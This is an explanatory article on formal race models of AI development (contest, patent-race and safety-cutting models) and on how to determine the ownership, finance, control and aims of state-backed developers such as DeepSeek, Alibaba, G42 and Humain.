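# AI races in which some developers are state-backed: how to model them and what changes

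## What a race model is, and what it predicts when every developer wants profit

An AI race is a competition among AI developers in which reaching a given level of capability first is worth more than reaching it later. Some developers are private companies that raise money from investors and seek a profit. Others depend on governments that own them, finance them or direct their work. A developer counts as state-backed if this involvement is large enough to change its choices. The extent of involvement varies widely, so state backing is a matter of degree. Governments can also want things from AI that a shareholder has no reason to pay for, such as acquiring a foreign technology, building national capability, or spreading adoption at home. A mixed race is one in which some developers pursue profit and others pursue goals of that kind.

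Economists and AI researchers study such competitions with race models, which formally describe developers who each choose how fast to advance, where finishing first is worth more than finishing later. Modellers use them to find out whether speed and danger rise or fall when something in the set-up changes, such as the size of the prize, the cost of computing, the number of rivals or a rival's goal. The models rarely yield a date or a forecast. Most models of AI races assume that every developer has the same goal, usually profit. A model of a race in which only some developers are state-backed has to start from that assumption even where it is false, because nobody can say what state backing adds without knowing how developers behave in its absence.

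### The parts of a race model

The players are the developers. Each has an objective, which is a formula for what it tries to maximise. For a company, this is usually the expected value of winning minus the cost of trying. The prize is whatever the winner gets and the others do not, such as a patent or a dominant position in a market. Each developer chooses how fast to go. To go faster, it buys more chips and hires more people, or skips tests that a slower developer would run.

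Models of AI races treat safety in one of two ways. In some, a developer chooses how careful to be, and more care slows it down. In others, the effort on safety stays constant and danger rises with speed, because people have less time to understand one system before the next arrives. Both kinds usually include a shared hazard, a risk of disaster that falls on every developer and on outsiders, whoever causes it. Ordinary commercial races lack this hazard. A drug company that loses a patent race loses what it spent, but the winner's drug does it no further harm.

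Each developer chooses its speed based on what it expects the others to do. Its best response is the choice that best serves its objective, given what its rivals do. When every developer is at its best response to the others, none can gain by changing its choice alone. This combination of choices is a Nash equilibrium, and modellers use it as their prediction. Possibly no developer likes the equilibrium, and often all of them would prefer to slow down together. Developers may move toward it without solving any equations, through small reactions such as cutting a corner because a rival has just cut one.

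### Two developers and a prize of 100

The smallest useful race model has two developers. The numbers in the example below are invented to keep the arithmetic easy and are not estimates for real companies.

Developer 1 chooses speed effort x1 and developer 2 chooses x2, where speed effort means the resources that a developer puts into advancing capability. Each wins with a probability equal to its share of the total, so developer 1 wins with probability x1/(x1 + x2). The winner gets a prize worth V and the loser gets nothing. Effort costs c per unit, win or lose. Developer 1's objective is therefore

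V · x1/(x1 + x2) − c · x1

and developer 2's is the same with the subscripts exchanged.

Write X for total effort, x1 + x2. One more unit of effort by developer 1 raises its chance of winning by x2/X². The unit is worth V · x2/X² and costs c, and developer 1 keeps adding effort until the two are equal. That happens when x2 = X²/w1, where w1 is V/c. The ratio w is the effective stake: the extra value of winning over losing, divided by the full cost that the developer counts for one unit of speed effort. The same reasoning for developer 2 gives x1 = X²/w2. Adding the two equations and dividing by X leaves

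X = w1w2/(w1 + w2), with x1 = X²/w2 and x2 = X²/w1.

Developer 1's chance of winning is w1/(w1 + w2), its share of the two stakes. The formulas allow the developers to have different stakes, so the example can model a mixed race. A government's goals can change the numerator of w, and its subsidies can change the denominator.

For the profit-only baseline, let V = 100 and c = 1 for both developers. Both stakes are then 100 and total effort X is 50, so each developer spends 25 and together they spend half the prize. Each has an even chance of winning 100, so its expected profit is 50 − 25 = 25.

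Both developers could do better by agreeing to spend less. If each spent 5, each would still win half the time and would expect a profit of 45. But either could then gain by spending more. The best response to a rival's effort x2 is √(w1 · x2) − x2, which is about 17 when x2 = 5. Switching to 17 would raise a developer's expected profit from 45 to about 60 and lower its rival's. The rival would then raise its effort too. The only pair of positive efforts at which neither developer can gain by changing its own is 25 and 25.

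Now suppose that each unit of total effort adds 0.2 percentage points to the probability of a disaster that would hit both developers and everybody else. At X = 50 the risk is 10%. In this baseline the private developers ignore that harm, so they would spend 25 each however much risk a unit of effort added. This assumption is extreme, since a disaster would presumably ruin the company that caused it, and it has to be dropped once the other parts of the model are in place. For now it keeps the model simple, because higher total effort raises the risk but the risk has no effect on effort.

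Adding developers of the same kind raises total effort but lowers each developer's effort. With three, each spends about 22 and the total is about 67, which puts the risk at about 13%. With four, each spends just under 19, the total is 75 and the risk is 15%.

### The ancestry in patent races

The rule that a contestant's chance equals its share of effort has a long history in the economics of research and development, where firms race for a patent. Loury (1979), in *Market structure and innovation*, described a number of identical firms that each pay for research at the outset. The money buys a random completion date, and a firm that spends more has a higher rate of success at every moment. The firm with the earliest date takes the whole reward. Its chance of being first works out as its own research rate divided by the sum of everybody's rates. If the rate rises one for one with spending,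 and money later is worth as much as money now, Loury's firms have exactly the objective of the two developers above. Baye and Hoppe (2003), in *The strategic equivalence of rent-seeking, innovation, and patent-race games*, made this kinship a subject in its own right. (Rent-seeking is the economists' term for spending on a contest over a prize that the spending does not enlarge.)

In Loury's model, each firm invests less as more rivals join, yet the first discovery comes sooner because more firms are looking. For a fixed number of firms, each invests more than would be best for society, because it counts the improvement in its own odds of winning and ignores the drop in its rivals' odds.

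The result about individual effort depends on when firms pay their costs. Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market structure and innovation*, kept most of Loury's set-up but had firms pay part of the cost in advance and the rest as a running expense, which stops when somebody succeeds. Each firm then invests more, not less, when rivals join. A firm with fast rivals expects the race to end soon, so it expects a high rate of spending to cost less in total. The two models therefore give opposite predictions about whether a new entrant will make existing developers hurry. AI companies have both kinds of cost, since they pay for data centres largely in advance and for salaries and electricity as they go. Both models predict that a new entrant speeds up the race as a whole, so that prediction is safer.

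In *A Dynamic Game of R and D*, Reinganum (1982) models firms that choose how much to spend over time, up to a date at which everyone gives up. They spend at a rising rate as that date approaches. The innovator receives a payoff, and imitators, who copy at once and at no cost, receive a smaller one. Every firm moves faster if the innovator's payoff is raised and slower if the imitators' payoff is raised. More rivals raise effort when patents are perfect, but they may lower it when imitators receive a payoff.

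*Rent Dissipation in R&D Races* (Doraszelski, 2008) shows how much research effort depends on the loser's payoff. Two identical firms race for an innovation worth 0.23 to the winner, in arbitrary units. When the loser gets nothing, each firm's effort is 0.167, nearly twice the 0.085 they would choose jointly. When the loser can copy the innovation immediately and also gets 0.23, each firm's effort is 0.073, little more than half the 0.129 they would choose jointly. Firms try to pre-empt each other when losing is worth less than staying in the race, because a rival's progress then threatens them. When losing is worth more, they benefit from a rival's progress, so each waits for the other to bear the expense.

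Overinvestment is therefore a property of races in which the winner takes nearly everything, including the running example. But the example leaves out the joint benefit of finishing sooner, which the patent models include. In Doraszelski's race, the firms benefit jointly when effort brings the innovation forward, so their best joint plan involves some effort. In the running example, somebody wins the same prize at any speed, so the best joint plan is to spend next to nothing.

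### Racing by cutting safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) adds the risk of a disaster, which patent-race models leave out. Published in *AI & Society* in 2016, it is the earliest formal model of an AI race that later work builds on. Each team has a fixed capability, drawn at random between zero and a maximum µ. Teams choose a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety, but not how much to spend. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's safety level.

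Success is worth 1 to the winner, a disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and a rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e (enmity) measures how much a team dislikes a rival's victory. A team with e = 0 does not care who wins, while one with e = 1 regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) restates the model with companies as players and profits as the prize. On that reading, enmity need not mean hatred, and a company's e is close to 1 if second place leaves it with nothing and lower if the first mover's advantage is modest.

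If no team knows anybody's capability, including its own, all n teams choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team then lowers its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by the size of the cut divided by µ. Each extra win is worth s · e to the team, the difference between its own success and a rival's. The cut also makes disaster more likely, but only if that team wins, which happens one time in n. The expected gain equals the expected loss when s = µ/(en). If that figure exceeds 1, every team chooses complete safety.

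This explains two of the paper's main results, that teams skimp more on safety when enmity is greater and when there are more teams. Greater enmity raises the value of taking a win from another team. With more teams, each is less likely to win, so its expected loss from its own lapses is smaller, while its gain from a slightly higher score stays the same. A higher µ has the opposite effect, because skimping is pointless when differences in skill are large compared with what a team can gain by it.

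The surprising result concerned information. The probabilities of disaster below come from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas with µ = 2, which means that skill can vary over a range twice as wide as safety can.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
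| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

A team that knows it is weak has little chance of winning unless it takes risks, so it takes them. When all capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races. Suppose the leader is ahead of the runner-up by a margin Δ and chooses safety level s. To draw level, the runner-up must lower its own safety to s − Δ, which is then its probability of success. Letting the leader win gives it a payoff of (1 − e)s. The two are equal when s = Δ/e, which is the highest safety level the leader can choose without making it worthwhile for the runner-up to compete, so a leader with a thin margin takes almost no precautions.

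More information and more teams do not always raise the risk. The risk is always lowest when no team knows any capability, even its own, but when µ and e are both low, it can be safer for all capabilities to be public than for each team to know only its own. With two teams and both parameters at 0.5, the risk is 67% when everything is public and 78% when each team knows only its own capability. Adding teams can also lower the risk if each knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. At µ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to 1.3%, because only weak teams take big risks and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

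Bova and colleagues used the same modelling approach to study a pledge by companies to donate part of any enormous profits from AI. The pledge narrows the gap between winning and losing. If the winner gives away half the prize, and the companies regard a donation as 40% as bad as a disaster, the effect is the same as multiplying enmity by 0.625. In the model, this gap is almost the only part of a company's motives that affects safety. Armstrong and colleagues gave every team the same enmity, e, and mentioned unequal enmity only in a footnote, as a possible refinement.

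A race model's predictions also depend on who suffers the disaster. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which an unsafe developer moves faster but risks a setback that wipes out all its gains. In the basic version, the setback affects only that developer. Developers copy whichever strategy is doing well rather than calculating an equilibrium. When the goal is near and carelessness makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, safe conduct is better for the group once the probability of a setback exceeds 33%, but imitation spreads safe conduct only above 78%. Regulation helps in the range between. Below 33%, the group does better with unsafe conduct, and when the goal is distant, it would benefit from more risk-taking under some conditions. These results also hold when the racers share the setback. But the model measures welfare as the developers' average payoff,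 which excludes harm to anyone else, so its case for encouraging risk is sound only if that harm can be ignored.

### How much of the hurry comes from the prize

Developers move faster than they would if they chose their speed jointly, because each wants to reach the prize first and each bears only part of the danger its speed creates. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (November 2026), Gan tries to measure these two effects separately.

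The model has three frontier AI companies going through a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab devotes a constant share of its compute (chips and data centres) to capability research, 5% to safety research, and the rest to serving customers. Slower progress lets safety knowledge accumulate before the most dangerous systems exist, but it also prolongs exposure to the systems already running. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three have at stake. If there is no catastrophe, one lab wins a commercial prize. Arriving earlier improves a lab's chances, with a one-year head start multiplying its odds against a rival by 2.5.

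Gan's central quantity is the value of a month, the amount by which one more month of delay would cut cumulative hazard. In a race of three labs, a lab that could arrive a month sooner gains 0.25% because money now is worth more than money later, and another 2.5% from better odds of winning the prize, or 2.75% in all. It weighs this gain against the extra hazard, but counts only its own third of that hazard. So it keeps speeding up until the value of a month reaches three times 2.75%, about 8.3%. For N labs the threshold is Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where r is the monthly discount rate, κ is the sensitivity of the odds to a month's head start, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs have at stake. A common rule moves all the labs at once, so no lab gains on another and the whole hazard counts. The labs then stop speeding up when the value of a month reaches 0.25%.

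| Forces at work | Threshold, % a month | Share of compute for research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and uncounted hazard (racing) | 8.3 | 50% | 75% |
| Contest only | 2.75 | 3.1% | 33% |
| Uncounted hazard only | 0.75 | 0.33% | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.25 | 0.06% | 6% |

Racing labs finish the takeoff period in 18 months, while labs under the common rule take 69. The contest's share of the difference in risk depends on whether the contest or the uncounted hazard is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. Removing the uncounted hazard first lowers the probability to 33%, so removing the contest afterward closes only the remaining 39% of the gap. The average of the two shares is 65%. The order matters because the forces multiply. A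 lab that counts a third of the hazard gives three times the relative weight to every private reason for speed, including the prize. The contest's share also depends on how dangerous racing is. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the contest explains 69% of the gap when removed first and 20% when removed second. The average drops to 44%, and uncounted hazard becomes the larger force.

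Gan makes plain that much of this rests on assumption. The 18 months, the 75% and the number of companies come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed the prize's share of the stakes (one half), the discount rate, a doubling of compute every six months and the way hazard rises with capability. The racing labs' 50% research share is an imposed target, and Gan chose the sensitivity κ to meet it. The contest's large part in the 8.3% threshold is therefore whatever remains after discounting and uncounted hazard contribute 0.75%. For some inputs no value of κ works, for example when the takeoff period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months or its catastrophe probability is below about 11.8%.

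The figure of 69 months is peculiar because the labs under the common rule spend almost nothing on capability research and rely on hardware that keeps doubling, which means growth of nearly 3,000-fold over that period. If the rule may delay arrival by at most a year, the best it can achieve is arrival in 30 months with a 47% probability of catastrophe. The common rule is also not the best policy for society, because it maximises the labs' joint payoff, which excludes consumers' gains and outsiders' losses.

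The direction of the effects holds despite these reservations, but the model can mislead about motive. κ captures everything that makes racing labs faster than discounting and uncounted hazard would, so it would also capture a non-commercial reason for arriving early. Suppose one of the three labs were racing for national standing. A modeller who fitted the model to the same target would mistake that motive for stronger commercial competition, and would then expect a remedy aimed at commercial rewards to slow a developer that does not care about them.

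Gan's labs also respond more sharply to the number of competitors than the developers in the running example do. When the number of labs rises from two to four, the share of compute each puts into research rises from 11% to the 95% maximum, and the probability of catastrophe rises from 53% to 81%. These figures are based on the assumption that adding a lab does not increase the hazard if all labs move at the same given speed. If each lab instead adds a constant amount of hazard, individual labs may slow down as others enter, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

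### What the models assume about motive

Loury's firms, the teams of Armstrong and colleagues, and Gan's labs differ in what they choose and how they win, but hardly in what they want. Within each model, all players share one objective. The solutions depend on this, because players who want the same thing to the same degree behave alike in equilibrium, or differ only through randomly drawn capability. Newer work keeps this assumption while varying other features. Gan considers labs that publish every capability finding at once and so lose the reason to race, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn examine how a fragmented industry shifts its resources toward speed, and Fudenberg and Koh follow two firms under a common disaster hazard. In the running example, the players have the same motive when w1 = w2.

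The developers in the running example also value the prize only for what it earns. None of them would pay to have the technology inside a particular country, to see the public use it, or to deny it to somebody else. Enmity is the closest thing to such a preference, and every developer has the same level of it. A government may value winning at far more than V, or may want something that winning does not deliver.

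In the baseline, every developer pays its own costs and stops adding effort when the next unit is not worth its cost, which keeps effort at 25. A developer whose government pays part of the cost has a smaller c. A developer that expects a rescue whatever happens has a soft budget constraint and may not stop at the level the formula gives.

A losing developer gets nothing in the baseline, and every loser gets the same amount in the models of Reinganum and Doraszelski. Losers would get different amounts if one side were better placed to buy, copy or steal what the winner has made. A developer's runner-up value, β, is the share of the prize it still gets when its rival wins. So far, β has been zero for both developers. A positive β reduces the difference between winning and losing, which reduces the effective stake.

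The last assumption is that developers give no weight to harm to people outside the race. A developer in the running example ignores harm altogether. A lab in Gan's model counts only the danger to its own stake, which is a third of the damage to the industry, and a team in the model of Armstrong and colleagues counts only the loss of everything it hoped to gain. A government answerable to the people outside the race might weigh their losses heavily, but one that expected the damage to fall abroad might not.

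## Finding out what a state-backed developer wants

The label "state-backed" does not establish whether a government changes a developer's goals or costs, so a modeller has to find out who owns the developer, who finances it, and who can direct its decisions. Each question needs its own evidence because the answers often differ and affect different parts of the model. Finance can lower the developer's cost of effort, while control over its decisions can change its objective. Ownership determines who collects the profits, but on its own it may not affect how fast the developer goes.

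### Which documents to read

The search for a developer's owners starts with the company register and, if the company is listed, its annual report and stock-exchange filings. If a shareholder is a partnership or a holding company, the search has to continue through that entity until it reaches people, listed companies or public bodies. Registers show shares of capital but omit side agreements and voting rights, which a shareholder agreement can distribute quite differently from capital.

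Private companies may disclose very little. DeepSeek, an AI laboratory in Hangzhou, never announced its first sale of shares to outsiders. Some of the best public evidence about the price came from a stock exchange filing by Anhui Korrun, a luggage maker. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b*, a Reuters report from July 2026, Korrun disclosed that a fund it had joined paid 2.9 billion yuan for 0.8265% of DeepSeek, which implies a value of 350.88 billion yuan for the whole company. The filing left open whether the fund had bought new or existing shares, and what rights came with them.

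State finance includes much more than shareholdings. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025), a study of China's industrial policy for AI, describes tools that include state investment funds, vouchers for subsidised computing, a national network of data centres, state-backed laboratories and purchasing by local governments. The useful documents are therefore grant notices, budgets, procurement records and investment fund reports. These seldom give the value of help in kind, such as computing below the market price, and they cannot show whether a developer expects the government to rescue it later.

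Governments also announce investments before they make them. In November 2026, the Cato Institute's *President Trump's Equity Deals and the Senate Defense Bill* counted 41 companies in which the US government had taken or sought a stake. Fifteen of the deals had closed, four had closed in part, and the other 22 had only been announced.

Direction is the hardest of the three to document. Articles of association, shareholder agreements and lists of directors show who holds formal power inside the company. Statutes, licences and export rules show what power the government has from outside, even if it owns no shares. Neither kind of document records a phone call from an official, or a founder who guesses what a ministry would like and does it without being asked. The best supplement is a case where the government and the developer wanted different things, because the outcome shows who prevailed.

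The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's Ascend chips instead of Nvidia's, before any state investor held shares in the company. DeepSeek tried to train its next model on the Huawei chips but had persistent technical problems, so it went back to Nvidia for training and kept Huawei for running the finished model. If the report is right, officials with no stake in DeepSeek could influence its choice of chips but could not make it keep training on Huawei's after the attempt failed.

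A government may make the final decision on which chips a laboratory imports but have no say in what it researches. Modellers therefore have to ask separately who directs each choice in the model, such as speed, hardware, publication and precautions.

### Seven answers, and why some of them are surprising

The table gives the position in November 2026, except for its first row.

| Developer | Who owns it | Who finances it | Who can direct it |
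|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, until June 2026 | Its founder, almost entirely | The founder's hedge fund | The founder, under some official pressure |
| DeepSeek now | Its founder, about two thirds | The founder, private companies, state funds and state companies | The founder, with the same official pressure and one small state vote |
| Alibaba | Public shareholders | Its own revenue and capital markets | Management, under regulators |
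| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Public institution without shareholders | Largely government | Government |
| G42 (Abu Dhabi) | Emirati state and royal interests, with US minority investors | The same investors, and customers | Its chairman, a senior state official; Washington, over chips |
| Humain (Saudi Arabia) | The Saudi state, through its sovereign wealth fund | Largely the same fund | Its chairman, the crown prince; Washington, over chips |
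| OpenAI | A non-profit foundation, Microsoft, SoftBank and others | Private investors and an Emirati state-linked fund | Its board, under US law |

DeepSeek is the most useful case because state money arrived at a known time. High-Flyer, founder Liang Wenfeng's quantitative hedge fund, had paid for most of DeepSeek's research since 2023. Exame's *Fundo estatal chinês negocia liderar primeira rodada de investimento na DeepSeek* (2026) put Liang's control at about 84.29% after a reorganisation in April 2026, and the *Financial Times* put it at 89.5%, either of which meant that nobody could outvote him.

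Reports conflict about which state fund then invested. In May, the *Financial Times* reported that the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, a state semiconductor investor usually called the Big Fund, was in talks to lead the round, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek nears US$45 billion valuation as China's "Big Fund" leads investment talks*. In June, after the round closed, two US outlets instead named the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund. The Information put the fund's investment at 1 billion yuan, according to 世界新聞網's *DeepSeek完成首輪融資 傳獲超過500億人民幣*, a summary in the Chinese-language World Journal. The *Wall Street Journal* put it at about $150 million, according to 聯合新聞網's *DeepSeek完成首輪融資 估值在中國AI新創企業中最高*, from Taiwan's United Daily News group. These are the same amount at the exchange rate of the time.

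The company register shows that the national AI fund was the direct state investor in DeepSeek. *DeepSeek完成首轮融资 多家A股公司间接参股* (2026), a report in 证券时报 (*Securities Times*), gives the entries after the change of 14 July: 0.28% for the fund and 8.52% for a partnership that pools other investors' money. At the value implied by the luggage maker's filing, 0.28% of DeepSeek is worth 0.98 billion yuan, so the fund paid about 1 billion yuan, or 2% of a round of about 51 billion.

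The Big Fund is not among the new direct shareholders. The May report could still have been accurate, since it described talks, not a purchase. The Big Fund's third phase was a founding partner of the national AI fund in January 2025, so some of its money may have reached DeepSeek through that fund.

The state's stake was only 0.28%, but its terms were unusual. According to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*, other investors had to pay into a partnership that Liang manages, without votes and with a five-year ban on selling, while the national AI fund invested directly and kept its voting rights. The fund cannot outvote an owner with a large majority, but its vote may give it better information, or simply let officials signal that they regard the company as important.

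Far more state money came in with the second round, which appeared in the company register in November. *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (杨, 2026) lists China Mobile and China Telecom, both state-owned, among the investors. A later World Journal report, 世界新聞網's *DeepSeek2輪融資新增31股東 新估值超6000億 再刷新中國AI業紀錄*, put the state's share at more than a fifth of 105.5 billion yuan, or over 21 billion. The partnership through which this money passed holds 17.265% of DeepSeek, so the state's share of it is at least 3.5% of the company. The state's total stake is somewhat higher, because the national AI fund has its own stake and several state banks hold an interest through a green development fund that joined the first round.

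State money changed DeepSeek's finances a good deal but gave the state no formal control. Liang still holds about 67.42%, by the estimate in IT之家's *DeepSeek 新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权*, and owns 99% of the firm that manages the new partnership. Investors who asked for better terms were mostly told there was no room to negotiate, 杨 reported, and at least one state investor stayed out because its own rules barred such a structure.

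RAND classifies Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company that makes the Qwen models, as a commercial developer. Its shares trade in New York and Hong Kong, and it funds its AI work from its own business. But in January 2023 the *Financial Times* reported that a body under China's internet regulator had taken a 1% stake in one of Alibaba's media subsidiaries. Such "golden shares" often come with a board seat, so a 1% stake in a subsidiary can bring more influence than a 4% stake in DeepSeek. That influence probably covers what the subsidiary publishes, not what Alibaba's AI researchers work on.

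All three questions have the same answer for Shanghai AI Laboratory, which RAND classifies as public. It has no shareholders and no profit to maximise, so a model cannot treat its goals as profit with adjustments. Its budgets and procurement notices can show what it buys but not how much freedom its researchers have. The laboratory also has closer ties to business than its public status suggests, since it developed its first InternLM language models with the private company SenseTime.

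In the Gulf, ownership and direction of a developer can rest with the same person. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman launched Humain in May 2025 and chairs it. But both companies depend on US chips, and the US government attaches conditions to their export. Before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, G42 had agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems. A modeller who looked only at the shareholders would miss the US government's power to block the companies' supply of chips.

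The US government held no shares in US AI laboratories when talks about taking some became public. In June 2026, NOTUS reported preliminary discussions about AI companies voluntarily ceding shares, according to CNA's *US officials eye government stakes in AI companies, NOTUS reports*. In July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that leading AI companies each give 5% to a US public fund, according to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. A few days later, PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reported that Anthropic had not discussed a stake with the White House. By the autumn, President Trump had said only "I might" about taking stakes, in an interview described in CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*.

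A stake might not let the government direct a developer. The US government's 9.9% stake in the chipmaker Intel, which Trump cited as a model, came without a board seat. The critics summarised in Thubron's *US government could take a stake in OpenAI* worry more about the government being both shareholder and regulator. But the government can already regulate a developer without owning shares in it. Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes* reported that the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's latest models in mid-2026, although it owned no part of the company.

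The only government investor documented in OpenAI's recent funding is MGX, a foreign investment company from Abu Dhabi. It took part in the November 2026 round, according to Arab48's *بمشاركة "سوفت بنك" و"إم جي إكس": تمويل جديد لـ"أوبن إيه آي* (2026). This is state finance, but nothing in Arab48's report suggests that it lets Abu Dhabi set OpenAI's goals.

### Does China want the frontier or adoption?

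Even where a government can direct a developer, a modeller still needs to know what the government wants. The longest argument about this concerns China. Some analysts read Chinese plans and funding as an attempt to build the most capable models and eventually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Others read them as an attempt to spread AI through industry and stop depending on foreign suppliers. The answer affects the race model because a government that wants to be first gains little from a good second place, while one that wants adoption may do nearly as well with a capable model that arrives a year late.

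The frontier reading has had official backing in Washington. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Supporters of this reading can point to Beijing's declared aim of leading the world in AI by 2030 and, since 2026, to the national AI fund's investment in DeepSeek. A few months after that investment, state investors supplied over twenty times as much. *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang, had told investors several times before the fund invested that he ranked AGI research above short-term profit. Eddie Wu, a co-founder and the chief executive of Alibaba, similarly told investors in February 2025 that AGI was the company's primary objective.

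RAND found that Chinese official discussion of AI concentrates on economic and industrial uses and is less abstract than talk in Washington of a race to AGI. Beijing wants an AI industry worth $100 billion by 2030 that creates more than $1 trillion of additional value in other industries. President Xi Jinping emphasised self-reliance at a Politburo meeting on AI in April 2025. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan, published that August after the RAND study, set numerical targets for use, with AI agents and AI-equipped devices to reach 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

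Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, gives a reason a government might choose this course. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that countries gained more from spreading general-purpose technologies such as electricity widely through their economies than from inventing them first. He has also argued that China is weaker at spreading technology than at inventing it. This is a theory about what makes countries powerful, so it cannot establish what Chinese officials want. It does show that a government could pursue adoption for strategic reasons and still see itself as competing with the United States.

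Spending offers some evidence. The national AI fund has about $8.2 billion for the whole sector and put roughly 2% of that into DeepSeek, while OpenAI alone raised $122 billion in commitments in March 2026. A government trying to buy the frontier outright would probably spend more. But Beijing may not need to spend much if private investors are eager to pay, and DeepSeek's second funding round weakens the argument from small sums. 杨 found that most of the industrial companies in that round wanted to work with DeepSeek on applications, and that many investors also invested partly to support Chinese models. China Mobile could have had both motives, since it is state-owned and sells cloud computing.

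Chips are a better test, because the two goals can conflict there. A government that wanted the best possible model soon would let its leading laboratory train on the best chips it could obtain from any country, and would concentrate scarce chips in a few places. Chinese officials instead encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei chips, and in September 2025, according to the *Financial Times*, the internet regulator told large technology companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. RAND also criticised the inefficient allocation of AI chips among Chinese companies.

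This evidence favours the self-reliance reading, at least for the near term, but it is not conclusive. The Nvidia chip was a weakened version, so refusing it did little to set back frontier development. And a country that expected to remain under export controls would need its own chips for a long frontier race too.

Separating founders from officials resolves much of the disagreement. Liang and Wu say that they pursue AGI, and their companies' work is consistent with that. The clearest official plans concern the use of AI and self-reliance. Founders and officials can cooperate without sharing an objective, since a strong open model that runs on Huawei chips serves both. Founders also have more than one interest. DeepSeek agreed to lead an investment in a robotics start-up, Winverse AI, and had earlier bought 2% of the robot maker Unitree, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek doubles funding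 round to 100bn yuan as valuation holds steady*. A model of DeepSeek should therefore begin with Liang's aims and add state goals where officials can enforce them, which for now is mainly in the choice of hardware.

### What conduct can reveal

Since people may misstate their aims, a modeller will want to check them against behaviour. In the running example's equilibrium, x2 = X²/w1 and x1 = X²/w2, so an observer who can measure both developers' efforts can rearrange these formulas to calculate the stakes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that developer 1, a private company, spends 24 and developer 2, which is state-backed, spends 36. Total effort X is then 60, which gives w1 = 3,600/36 = 100 and w2 = 3,600/24 = 150. Developer 2 behaves as if its stake were 50% larger than developer 1's.

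Different kinds of developer could produce the same effort of 36. A government that values victory at 150 and pays the full cost would do so. So would a profit-seeking company with a prize of 100 whose government pays a third of its bills, or an unsubsidised company whose home market makes the prize worth 150. An observer can infer only the effective stake from effort. That stake is the value of winning divided by the share of costs the developer pays, so many combinations of goals and costs produce the same figure. To tell them apart, the observer needs evidence of conduct that would differ between a company seeking profit and one serving the state.

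Low prices are the example commentators cite most often. DeepSeek made a 75% discount on its V4 Pro model permanent, which left it roughly 11 times cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for input and 35 times cheaper for output, by The Decoder's figures. A government might subsidize such prices to get factories and hospitals to adopt AI, but a company might also sell cheaply, even at a loss, to win customers and drive out competitors. The Business Times' *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs* reported that shares in two Chinese rivals, MiniMax and Z.AI, fell when DeepSeek released a new low-cost model in September 2026.

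A low price is also not necessarily below cost. Liang has said that his rule is to price slightly above cost, neither subsidising users nor making exorbitant profits, according to *AI界最強鯰魚！DeepSeek兩年衝出兆元身價 市場為何又開始懷疑？*, an article from the Taiwanese financial news site 鉅亨網. Outsiders cannot verify this without DeepSeek's accounts. How its prices change over time would be more informative. A company that was selling at a loss to gain market share should raise prices once competitors have left, whereas a developer serving a policy of AI adoption should keep them low, especially for domestic industry.

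Open weights, meaning trained model parameters published for others to run and adapt, are similarly ambiguous. RAND lists promoting open-source models among Beijing's policies, and free models plainly help adoption. They also help Alibaba, which can sell cloud services to people who use Qwen. Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, argued in October 2026 that open source was Europe's best opportunity in AI. *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026) observes that this advice fitted Alibaba's efforts to distribute Qwen worldwide. Liang's explanation is also commercial. He thinks that secrecy gives only short-lived protection in a fast-changing technology, and that a company's lasting value is in its team and culture. A laboratory that kept publishing after taking a clear lead, when secrecy would be most profitable, would give stronger evidence of a motive other than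 profit.

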